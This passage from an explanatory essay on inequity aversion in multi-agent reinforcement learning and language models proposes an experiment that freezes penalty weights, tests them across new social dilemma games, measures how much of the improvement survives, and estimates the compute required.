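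Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on tasks outside the training games, including repeated price-setting by two competing firms. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral version charged significantly less. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, both charged more than the equilibrium price, but the moral version still charged less.

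A preference taught in small games can therefore affect behaviour in a different one, though behaviour still depends on the prompt. Lu and colleagues also cite Cook and colleagues, who estimated inequality aversion from language models' choices and found that the models' preferences changed with how the task was framed. Neither result shows how a model would behave after learning from inequity penalties by trial and error.

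### An experiment that could settle the question

To tell whether the remedy is general or fitted to particular games, researchers would have to choose the weights on one set of games and test them on another. The tuning set should include at least one public goods dilemma and one commons dilemma. The agents should have both penalties, because the claim being tested is that one formula works in both kinds of game.

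The researchers would then freeze $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the trace decay, along with a rule for adjusting them to group size and episode length. The rule might keep the total penalty for a lead of one apple constant. Without such a rule, the remedy could fail in a new game only because the same values produce a stronger or weaker penalty there.

In each new game, they would train ordinary learners, agents with the frozen weights and agents with weights tuned for that game. The share of the possible improvement that survives without retuning is

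$$\frac{R_{\text{frozen}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}}{R_{\text{tuned}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where $R$ is a group's average collective return. If ordinary learners earn 200, tuned agents 1,000 and frozen agents 800, the share is 0.75. The same calculation with Nash welfare would show whether fairness carries over too. A rival such as the prosocial reward should get the same number of tuning runs, so that the comparison does not favour whichever method its authors tuned harder.

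A share near 1 across varied games would be good evidence that the remedy is general. If the share is near 0 but the tuned agents do well, the formula is useful but has to be fitted to each game. If even the tuned agents do no better than ordinary learners, the method does not work in that game and the share cannot be interpreted.

The new games should also change the convenient features one at a time. One version of Harvest could reduce the fine from 50 to 5, another could give agents different rewards per apple, and a third could hide rewards. Before training, researchers should write down which penalty they expect to matter in each game and why. That would test the explanations Hughes and colleagues gave after seeing their results.

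After training, the researchers would stop all learning and mix agents from separate runs with one another, with self-interested agents and with scripted partners. If inequity-averse agents cooperate only with their original partners, they have learned habits specific to those partners. If they cooperate with inequity-averse agents from other runs but lose out to self-interested agents, the problem is that self-interested agents can exploit them.

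The full experiment, with six new games, four kinds of agent and eight runs of each combination, would require 192 training runs. At 10 days per run, the shortest time that Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report, that is more than five years of computing on one machine, before any tuning. Smaller maps would reduce the computing time. For language models, researchers could adapt the procedure of Lu and colleagues. They would calculate the best choices under the Fehr–Schmidt function in a few payoff games, fine-tune a model on those choices, and test it in Cleanup and Harvest without further training.
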